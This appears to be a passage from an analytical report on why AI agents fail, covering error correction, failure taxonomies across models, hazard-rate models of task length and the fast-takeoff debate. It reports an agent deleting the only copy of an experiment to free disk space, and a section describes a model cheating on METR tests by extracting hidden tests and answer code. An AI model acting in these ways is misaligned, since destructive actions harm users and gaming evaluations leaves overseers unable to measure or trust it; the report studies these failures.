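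Outside games, some actions cannot be undone. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and 75% of them were irreversible. In one run the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Only a check before the deletion could have saved the experiment.

Most of the evidence on correction comes from work that is much easier to undo. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no action changed a shared or outside system. The values of r measured on research questions and isolated coding tasks may therefore be too high for agents that send emails, move money or edit company records.

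### Whether checking is a single ability

An agent may need the same knowledge to recognise an error as to avoid it. If it chooses the wrong statistical test because it does not know the right one, it will probably approve the choice on review. Agents would then be worst at correcting the kinds of error they make most often, and would get better at correcting them only as they learned more about the subject.

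DeepVerifier's results partly support this. Without the narrow questions, the verifier had to judge the whole answer, and it tended to solve the task again and make the same mistakes as the original agent. It caught only 48% of the wrong answers, compared with 71% for the full system. But this also shows how checking can be easier than doing the task. An agent that has to find a researcher's first publication must search widely, while a checker needs to find only one earlier paper to prove the answer wrong.

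Scout is better evidence that checking is a separate skill. It located the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. It could also do so in biological data analysis, although its training runs came only from software engineering and terminal work. But it improved results most on Terminal-Bench, the source of most of its training runs, so some of what it learned may apply mainly to that kind of task.

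The larger models' rankings also changed between domains. The best of six models found the exact first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. Gemini 3 Flash came fifth on the software runs and second on the terminal runs, while Qwen 3.5-397B fell from third to last. If finding errors were a single ability, the order should have changed less. Some of the variation reflects how readily each model reports an error. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to flag about two thirds of the failed software runs, whereas GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of them. However, about 39% of the runs GPT-5.5 flagged were correct.

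Error correction also involves several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. The desktop agents could sometimes return to an earlier state but did not try until someone told them to. The terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake and still failed, and DeepVerifier's agent often could not find the right answer after learning that its own was wrong. Adding only the ability to notice errors would have helped the terminal agents and DeepVerifier's agent very little.

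Some of the ability to catch errors may lie outside the model. A coding agent with good tests can learn from them that its work is wrong without having to judge the work itself, but the same model has no such tests when it writes a market report. If Rahman and colleagues are right about feedback, a developer could raise r considerably by writing better tests, but only for the work those tests cover.

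## How failures change as models get stronger

As models improve, the same missing ability may keep holding agents back, a different one may take its place, or the remaining failures may be scattered errors with no common cause.

### From GPT-4 to o1

In 2025, alongside their work on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues made an early comparison of 31 random failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later. They read each run and gave it one label.

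| Failure type | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, such as a command that kept returning the same error. It fell from 12 runs with GPT-4 to 2 with o1. A difference of one or two runs means little in samples this small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. Other models in the study differed in a similar way. GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash into a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, also made several bad edits to a file, but then rewrote the whole file from scratch.

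Part of the improvement may come from the harness. GPT-4 ran in a basic one that carried out whatever command the model wrote. The harness for o1 had the model propose six actions at each step, scored them and carried out the best, which gives an agent more chances to avoid repeating a mistake. The researchers used it because o1 had seemed to struggle with tools and responding to feedback, two of the weaknesses that newer models appear to have overcome.

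Newer models were also better at writing valid tool calls and reasoning with code. They still struggled when they lacked clear feedback, such as tests, or had to seek out information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that documented a programming interface, but agents usually guessed how the interface worked and read the file only after an error. In another, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the right encoding.

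Kwa and colleagues call such tasks "messier", and they scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each additional sign lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. Progress on the messier half should have been slower if those tasks required an ability that newer models had not acquired. However, none of the tasks scored above 8, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so success on the messiest real work could follow a different trend.

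### Shares of failures and numbers of failures

One type of failure can make up a larger share of all failures while occurring less often, as in the earlier example of planning and tool errors. Kwa and colleagues' data can illustrate this. GPT-4 failed about 70% of attempts at HCAST, their main set of longer tasks. If we assume o1 failed 50%, a rate between those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (42%), applying the shares from the transcripts gives these rough estimates.

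| Failure type | Share of failures, GPT-4 → o1 | Failures per 100 attempts, GPT-4 → o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning | 19% → 22% | 14 → 11 |
| Poor planning | 13% → 19% | 9 → 9 |
| Abandoning the task early | 26% → 50% | 18 → 25 |
| Repeating failed actions | 39% → 6% | 27 → 3 |
| All failures | 100% → 100% | 70 → 50 |

The share of reasoning errors rises slightly, while their number falls by about a fifth. Early abandonment rises in both share and number, but this does not show that o1 was more prone to giving up. An agent stuck in a loop can't go on to abandon the task for another reason, so once the loops are gone, some of those runs will get far enough to be abandoned.

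Newer results often give only each type's share of failures, not the number. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failed runs on business tasks by their most prominent sign of failure. Tool use accounts for 67% of failures for o3-pro, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, 96% for Claude Opus 5 and 97% for GPT-6 Astra. The share can rise even as the number of tool-use failures falls, which is what happened if Opus 5 failed at least 20% fewer runs than Opus 4.6. These figures therefore don't show that tool use becomes a tighter bottleneck as models improve. The tool-use category is also broad, so even a 97% share does not identify one missing ability.

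*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control devices, avoids the first problem by charting the number of failures for each model. It covers 27,252 failed first attempts by 22 models. The category labels, which a language model assigned, are less reliable than the totals. A second language model reviewed the 399 failures in one category and kept only 212 of them there.

### Whether stronger models fail in more isolated ways

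A stronger model might fail because of one isolated mistake, while a weaker one makes several that make each other worse. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among agents that investigate faults in computer systems, based on applying MAST's 14 failure modes to 310 runs. In the table below, average recall is the average share of the correct findings that an agent included in its answer.

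| Model | Average recall | Distinct failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The researchers also compared failed runs with successful ones. Across the three models, incorrect verification was the best predictor of failure, as it was in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. Kimi-K2 stopped too early more often in failed runs than in successful ones (by 46 points), and more often did not recognise when to stop (by 43 points). GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24% of its runs, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini. Repeating a step was again a poor predictor of failure, since it appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs.

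Sebin and colleagues contradict themselves about which faults are fatal. They first describe incorrect verification and mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions as fatal, then list both among the faults from which agents can recover. The comparison between failed and successful runs is more informative than either list.

They conclude that strong models typically hit an isolated bottleneck, which would be easier to fix. But failed runs would also contain fewer mistakes if a model became more reliable at everything. Suppose mistakes occur at random, any one of them ruins the run, and an agent makes an average of m mistakes per run. The average number in a failed run is m / (1 − e^(−m)). When m is 3, about 95% of runs fail, and a failed run contains 3.2 mistakes on average. When m is 0.3, about 26% fail, and a failed run contains 1.2 on average. The second agent's failures look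 isolated, but each could involve a different kind of mistake.

A fault can be called a bottleneck only if it recurs across many failed runs. Incorrect verification may meet this condition for Gemini, although it is linked with failure partly because of how the label is defined. The three models also come from different companies, so some of the differences between them may be unrelated to strength.

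Results on more open-ended work give less support to the idea that strong models have only a few faults in each failed run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) checks eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks for 45 patterns of failure. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest instances, at 1,396 (about 14 per run), and Qwen3.7-Max had the most, at 1,818 (about 18 per run). These figures are not comparable with Sebin and colleagues', because checking for 45 patterns will turn up more faults than checking for 14. But even the best of these agents had many faults in a typical run, and most of the frequent patterns appeared across the models. Two of the top five involved leaving a serious flaw or contrary evidence unaddressed. Engineering faults made up only 8% of all instances.

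### Faults that mainly affect weaker models

Some faults become much less important in stronger models. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with simulated users who, like real ones, leave out details, change their minds, contradict themselves or lose patience. Each of the 234 tasks has one version with an ideal user and six with difficult ones. GPT-5.4 did best, completing 37% of all versions. Even with ideal users, no model completed more than 45%.

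A language model then labelled every failed run from four representative models. Wrong parameters and unauthorised tool calls occurred mostly in the lightweight models. When a tool needed an exact identifier, these models often gave it ordinary words from the user's request or a made-up placeholder. Calling tools in the wrong order was the most common failure in all four models. Typically, the agent changed something before making the required lookup.

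The scoring rules may make this fault look more important than it is. An agent passes only if it makes every essential call in a reference solution, in the required order, and produces the right final state. An agent that made the correct booking without first looking up the room would fail. The rule is sensible when the lookup prevents harm, but it also fails some runs that a user would accept.

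*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about ordering errors. They were the rarest type of error for all six models it covers, at 0.6% to 4.4%, and the paper calls sequential reasoning a solved problem. The two benchmarks may label the same behaviour differently. For example, an agent that changes a booking without looking it up has both omitted a required call and made the change too soon.

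*GuardianAgentBench* also reports that stronger models tend to omit calls while weaker ones make wrong calls, but its own figures fit this poorly. Omitted calls accounted for 55–57% of failures for both GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two lowest-scoring models, and the much higher-scoring GPT-5.2 Pro. Each model's mix of failures varied by less than 3 percentage points between harnesses, so the mix seems to depend on the model, but not simply on how strong it is.

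The weakest models often do not finish the task. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the smallest models fail most often by reaching the step limit, which accounts for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Stronger models more often finish with the wrong output, a category that could cover almost any remaining weakness. Basic operation of the harness therefore seems to be a bottleneck for small models that larger models have mostly overcome.

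### A bottleneck that moved

Researchers can test whether a bottleneck has moved by giving the same help to an older and a newer model. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated security tasks in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. An agent had to find a randomly generated value, complete other steps and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10 of its first 15 runs. In nine of those failures, the model had never found the value, although from the scores alone it seemed unable to remember it.

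The researchers suspected that the agent was confusing two kinds of connection, so they wrote a hint that explained the difference without revealing where the value was. They compared the hint with an irrelevant message of the same length on 92 versions of the task, then repeated the experiment unchanged with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They excluded a few runs interrupted by technical faults.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
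|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with the irrelevant message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the value, with the hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task after finding the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| Completed the task, with the irrelevant message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, with the hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |

The hint removed most of the older model's failures, which is strong evidence of a bottleneck. The newer model almost always found the value without help, and the hint made it less likely to find it. Most of its failures came later in the task. A developer who had built the hint into a product for Gemini 2.5 Flash would have had good reason to remove it when switching to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

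But the newer model completed fewer tasks overall, so this experiment does not show how failures change as agents get better at a task. Shao and colleagues did not identify the cause of the later failures. The harness could be partly responsible, since they kept the old limits on response length and consecutive formatting errors, which may not have suited the newer model. The result does show that a diagnosis for one model can be wrong for its successor. Rakhsha and colleagues similarly found that larger and smaller models benefited from different kinds of help.

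*GameXpert-Bench* (2026) gives an example from game development in which one model's main weakness seems to have disappeared in the next. Claude Opus 4.8 found extra bugs but sometimes declined to repair them. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, had no dominant failure mode, and its small losses mostly concerned the scope of the work. These descriptions come from reading selected runs, so they are suggestive rather than quantitative.

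### What frontier models still get wrong

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample, about 6,000 failed runs on hard tasks by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model checked the runs for 12 kinds of failure. Its labels agreed moderately well with human labels (κ = 0.51, compared with 0.66 between two groups of people).

The three models failed in similar ways. Wrong factual answers appeared in 23–27% of the runs, depending on the model and harness, and algorithmic bugs in 15–23%. In another 5–10%, the agent's work passed the tests it was given but failed the hidden ones. Invalid code appeared in about 1%. Some problems depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 ran into obstacles such as missing software or blocked network access in 9.3% of runs in a general-purpose harness, but in 3.5% of runs in OpenAI's own harness.

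Shi and colleagues attribute the most common failures to gaps in understanding the task, knowledge of the subject and reasoning, but their labels for these failures mostly describe errors in the finished work. An algorithmic bug, for example, can be an off-by-one error, two swapped parameters or a missed special case, and training an agent to avoid one of these might not prevent the others. The results therefore fit scattered errors better than a single narrow gap, though the labelled failures could still share a cause.

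But scattered errors need not be random. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness into 536 specific descriptions, about one for every two failures. One describes an agent that transfers a customer to a human and then omits the required closing steps. Some of these faults persist when the model or harness changes, and related agents share more of them. *CritICL* (2026) likewise finds that weak and strong models from the same family have similar rankings of failure modes, though the frequencies differ. Strong agents may therefore have many small gaps that recur reliably, each causing only a few failures.

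Faulty tasks also cause a larger share of failures as models improve. If 5 tasks in 100 are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that fails 50, and half of the failures of an agent that fails 10. Shi and colleagues' reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In four of the rejected tasks, the simulation never produced the event that the scoring software was waiting for, and one agent spent 36 hours receiving empty notifications.

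### When cheating counts as failure

A strong model's measured performance can depend heavily on what the evaluators count as a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same type of harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

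METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several informative long tasks and widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

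The lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is at least 24 times longer, even though both are calculated from the same behaviour.

Cheating fits neither explanation of agent failure. An agent that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so cheating does not show that it lacked an ability. Exploiting a test is also not a random slip like misreading a number. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might change the measured time horizon without making the model more capable.

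## How much one added ability could improve performance

If agents fail many tasks because they lack the same ability, adding it could improve their performance abruptly. Since at least 2008, researchers have debated whether AI could improve in this way. Most of them were discussing AI as a whole, not agents, but much of the reasoning also applies to agents.

### The argument for a missing piece

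Suppose a task needs 20 abilities, and two agents both seem 95% complete. Agent A has all 20, but each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes 36% of its tasks (0.95²⁰), and perfecting any one ability raises that to just 38%. Agent B has 19 perfect abilities and lacks the twentieth. It completes no tasks until a developer adds that ability, and then it completes all of them. Those who expect sudden progress think real systems can resemble agent B.

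Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this view in a published discussion with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He writes that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the intelligence of a system with all 20. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In his view it contained very little that was new, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He also imagines developers who have built everything a chimpanzee's mind contains, including perception, concepts and memory for events and skills, and who then add reflection and get something like a human mind.

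Yudkowsky was answering Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano doubted that AI needs a "secret sauce", a single ingredient without which no system could become generally capable. He thought such ingredients had been uncommon in the history of technology, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He also argued that developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they will build a crude version of any very valuable ability early, even if that makes the system slower or more expensive. A system that gains the full ability would then replace one that was only slightly worse.

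The economist Robin Hanson had opposed Yudkowsky on similar grounds in 2008, in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In a later summary on Overcoming Bias, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the key question is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He cites research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Broadly useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones. In another Overcoming Bias post, he argues that one team could get far ahead only if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", arriving in fewer and larger packages than progress in other technologies. His evidence shows that large single gains are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

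They disagree most about why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees with similar brains. Yudkowsky thinks the difference shows that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in general ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for useful work, so nothing pushed it to produce a crude version of general intelligence first, as developers would. Hanson credits culture, which he says brings only minor benefits until a species can support enough of it. Under his explanation, the brain did not have to improve much, but a small change could still have a sudden effect.

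Yudkowsky's own earlier account also makes a single missing piece less likely. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he suggested that a series of improvements separated humans from chimpanzees, each making the next more likely. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI's capabilities.

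### Removing one cause of error

For agents, the size of the gain depends on how an ability's absence causes failures. Suppose several kinds of error can each ruin a run, and each kind has a constant hazard. The total hazard is their sum:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

If one kind accounts for a share s of the total, removing it leaves a hazard of (1 − s)λ. The half-life h then grows to

new half-life = h / (1 − s)

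Removing a cause that accounts for half of the hazard doubles the half-life. A tenfold increase requires removing 90% of the hazard or, equivalently, having the agent repair 90% of its errors.

We can compare such a gain with ordinary progress by calculating the number of doublings it equals, log₂(1 / (1 − s)). The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the recent doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, down from about seven months in Kwa and colleagues' data. The table uses a doubling time of four months.

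| Share of hazard removed | Half-life multiplied by | Equivalent progress | Success on a task completed 10% of the time before | Success on a task completed 50% of the time before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.3 months | 16% | 57% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 months | 32% | 71% |
| 75% | 4 | 8 months | 56% | 84% |
| 90% | 10 | 13 months | 79% | 93% |

Even if the lack of one ability caused half of all fatal errors, adding it would therefore bring only about four months of progress at once. That would be a noticeable improvement for a single release, but developers would probably have soon reached the same point by other means.

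How much a fix helps also depends on what developers have already fixed. Suppose an agent has ten causes of failure with equal hazards. Removing one lengthens the half-life by 11%. When only two are left, removing one doubles the half-life, although its own hazard hasn't changed. A fault that hardly matters in a weak agent can therefore seriously limit the performance of a strong one.

### Adding an ability that some tasks require

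If an agent completely lacks an ability, it cannot do any task that needs it. Suppose 40% of tasks need the missing ability and the agent completes 70% of the others. Its overall success rate is 0.6 × 70%, or 42%. If a developer adds the ability and the agent then also completes 70% of the tasks that need it, the overall rate rises to 70%.

The gain is the share of tasks that were impossible multiplied by the success rate on the rest, in this case 0.4 × 70%, or 28 percentage points. For an agent that completed only 20% of the tasks it could attempt, the same ability would raise overall success from 12% to 20%, a gain of 8 points. Adding a missing ability therefore improves performance a lot only if the agent is already good at everything else the tasks require.

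Even accurate failure labels would overstate the gain from adding a missing ability. Without it, the agent fails 58 of 100 tasks, and 40 of those failures (69%) involve the missing ability. But 12 of those 40 tasks would still fail for other reasons, so adding the ability prevents only 28 of the 58 failures (48%).

The jump can look much larger on a chart of time horizons. Suppose 40% of tasks at every length are impossible for an agent because it lacks one ability, and the agent has a constant half-life h on the others. Its overall success rate starts at 60% on the shortest tasks and falls to 50% at a length of only 0.26h. With the ability, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% until h, so its 50% time horizon is 3.8 times as long, or nearly two doublings.

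Its 80% horizon changes even more. The agent had none before the addition, since it could complete at most 60% of tasks at any length. Removing one of several constant hazards, by contrast, lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor. Ord points out that a steadily falling hazard would explain why Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 and 213 days. This suggests that past progress came mostly from fewer errors of all kinds, but the evidence is weak because the doubling time for the 50% horizon had a margin of about 40 days either way and METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve.

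### Fixing one of several fatal defects

Real agents often have several serious defects. Suppose an agent has four, each of which independently appears in 30% of runs and ruins any run in which it appears. The agent succeeds only when it avoids all four, which happens in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of runs.

| Defects remaining | Success rate | Gain from the latest fix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | |
| 3 | 34% | 10 points |
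| 2 | 49% | 15 points |
| 1 | 70% | 21 points |
| 0 | 100% | 30 points |

Fixing each of the four defects multiplies the success rate by about 1.43, but the last fix adds three times as many percentage points as the first. A team that happened to fix the last defect could easily conclude that it had found the real bottleneck, even though all four were equally harmful.

A team that fixed the first defect might be disappointed for the same reason. The defect appears in 39% of failed runs, but fixing it rescues only 14% of failed runs, because the other runs with this defect contain at least one more. If each defect has a constant hazard, this is the additive model with four equal causes, and fixing one lengthens the half-life by a third.

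### Half-lives and success rates

The same improvement can look small or large depending on how long the test tasks are and what the researchers measure. Suppose a developer halves an agent's error rate from 2% to 1% per step, and any error ruins the task. The agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, roughly doubles, but the change in its success rate varies widely with the length of the task.

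| Length of task | Success with 2% errors | Success with 1% errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 82% | 90% | 9 points |
| 50 steps | 36% | 61% | 24 points |
| 200 steps | 2% | 13% | 12 points |
| 1,000 steps | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost nothing |

The improvement on the 200-step task looks large or small depending on which rate is reported. The success rate rises more than sevenfold, but the agent still fails 87% of the time, compared with 98% before.

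Doubling the half-life raises the success rate on tasks of a given length by at most 25 percentage points, and only when the success rate was originally 25%. Multiplying the half-life by ten can add as much as 70 points, raising success from about 8% to 77%. Under the additive model, a single change that raises success by much more than 25 points on tasks of similar length must have removed more than half of the hazard.

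A large rise over a longer period is much weaker evidence of a new ability. If an agent's half-life doubles every four months, its success rate on a task that starts out four half-lives long will rise from 6% to 25%, 50% and then 71% over a year. The agent is only making steadily fewer errors, but someone who saw only the first and last figures might think developers had added a missing ability.

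### When mistakes cause more mistakes

Yudkowsky also expects jumps where a process amplifies itself. His example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. The neutrons from each split atom went on to split an average of k more atoms. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi calculated that the reactor would reach this threshold between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

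Something similar could happen in an agent's run if mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose each mistake leads to k others on average. While k is below 1, one original mistake produces an average total of

1 / (1 − k)

mistakes, counting itself. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 20 when k is 0.95. At 1 or above, the expected number grows for as long as the run lasts. If an agent were close to this threshold, a modest improvement in how it handles mistakes could have a very large effect.

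This mechanism matters only for agents that can make some mistakes and still succeed. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that answered without reasoning. This suggests that k was above zero for those models, but it does not show that k is near 1 for realistic agents.

### Which model the evidence favours

Repeated runs give mixed evidence. The agreement between METR's repeated runs fits the explanation that agents fail because they lack an ability the task requires. But Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency between runs, which fits random errors much better.

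The evidence from task length is also mixed. Performance declines gradually as METR's tasks get longer, which is consistent with a risk of failure that varies between tasks. It drops sharply in HORIZON's robot tasks, which is consistent with agents lacking an ability the tasks require.

Researchers who count the faults in failed runs usually find more than one per run, as Barke and colleagues did in most of their Magentic-One runs. This suggests that agents have several defects rather than one, as do the results of training one ability at a time. The largest gain Kang and colleagues measured from training a single ability, from 26% to 37%, is close to what fixing one of four equal defects would bring. But partly supplying a more important ability would produce the same gain, so the match could be a coincidence.

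The strongest evidence for a required ability comes from Shao and colleagues' security tasks, where one hint removed most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures. Those tasks were all versions of the same problem, so a single gap in the model's knowledge could make it fail most of them. A more varied benchmark will rarely have one requirement that so many tasks share. Adding one ability is therefore more likely to improve performance greatly on a narrow set of tasks than across all of an agent's work.

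### Cases of one addition

Christiano asked people who expect a fast takeoff for canonical examples of a secret sauce, meaning a new ingredient that produces a major advance. Yudkowsky's list, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, includes nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He chose these examples because they were major advances, so they cannot show how often a new ingredient produces one.

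Some of these cases also involved more than one new ingredient. Yudkowsky himself says that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, combined many pieces that had precedents elsewhere in AI. Hanson similarly credits the success of Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to combining many small contributions. A system's performance can jump when someone first puts all the parts together, even if no single part was the missing one.

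Hanson also mentions an unsuccessful attempt to supply a missing piece. The AI researcher Doug Lenat concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AI mainly lacked knowledge, and that a system would learn faster the more it knew. He then built Cyc, which contains a great deal of knowledge but still did not learn fast when Hanson wrote. Hanson allows that Cyc may have needed more knowledge, or a different kind. This shows that a claim about a missing piece is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that developers have not yet supplied enough of what is missing.

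Of the recent additions to language models, reasoning before answering is the most likely to have caused a jump in performance. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, it let models complete much longer tasks. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, saw a similar change in everyday use. He said in a talk that reasoning models brought a sudden leap on some tasks that AI had been bad at, while most progress, including in coding, had been steady. Reasoning did not help equally with everything, and long fiction remained a weakness.

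Mollick's main example of a removed bottleneck in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) is presentation slides. He writes that Claude and ChatGPT made slides by writing code, which worked but gave rather dull results. Google's NotebookLM instead used a new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to draw each slide as a picture. The language models could already summarise a document and choose what to put on each slide, so better images were enough to produce good presentations in many styles.

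The case is persuasive, but Mollick shows examples and does not measure success rates. Nano Banana Pro also combines two advances, a better image model and a capable language model that directs it. Mollick compares the new pictures with one that an AI drew from a similar request in 2021. Image quality improved gradually over those years, and the jump came when it was high enough for slides.

Mollick also describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical evidence. The system did in two days what would have taken people about 12 working years, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data. Mollick says these gaps caused fewer than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to take part because of them.

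Lack of email and file access caused less than 1% of the system's errors, so adding it would barely reduce the total. It would matter much more if those errors were the only reason to keep a person involved, because the work could then be fully automated. That is far from certain, because some of the other errors might also need a person's attention.

### Abilities that arrive in increments

In the three models, an added ability arrives complete. But developers usually know what their agents are bad at and are constantly working on it. Mollick notes in One Useful Thing that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back, and that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier. If an ability improves a little with every release, the agent's performance will also improve gradually.

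Suppose again that 40% of tasks require a missing ability, and that each of those tasks needs it ten times. As developers raise the ability's reliability from 50% per use to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the agent's overall success rate rises from 42% to 45%, 52%, 59% and 67%. The full rise to 70% is spread over several releases. But on the tasks that need the ability, the success rate rises from almost zero to 63%, so people who mainly do those tasks would see a much steeper improvement.

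Mollick expects "lurches forward" anyway. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the one technical or social problem that keeps a whole system from advancing. He argues that when companies solve such a problem, everything that depended on it can improve at once. This can happen even if the ability itself improves gradually, because, as the slides example shows, an ability can improve for years before it is good enough for a particular use. Companies also release new models at intervals, so users may get months of gradual improvement in one day.

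The most ambitious proposal for what agents are missing is a new kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that the human brain proves one can exist, and that discovering it would suddenly produce far more powerful AI. Brains do show that some such design is possible, but not that it is simple or that a developer could add it to today's agents as a component.

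Memory is a more specific candidate. Mollick names memory and real-time learning as possible next bottlenecks, and Hendrycks and colleagues and Karpathy have singled out the same gap. Many companies are working on the problem, though Mollick warns that it may be harder to solve than they expect. Developers already use crude substitutes, such as the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise, as Christiano's argument about incentives would predict.

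The benefit of better memory depends on how reliable the agent already is. Suppose a 40-hour job is impossible without better memory, and an agent that has it would face the same chance of failing in each hour it reaches. If the agent's half-life, the job length at which it succeeds half the time, were 10 hours, it would complete the job only 6% of the time, so most users would hardly notice the new ability. With a half-life of 80 hours, the same memory would raise success from zero to 71%.
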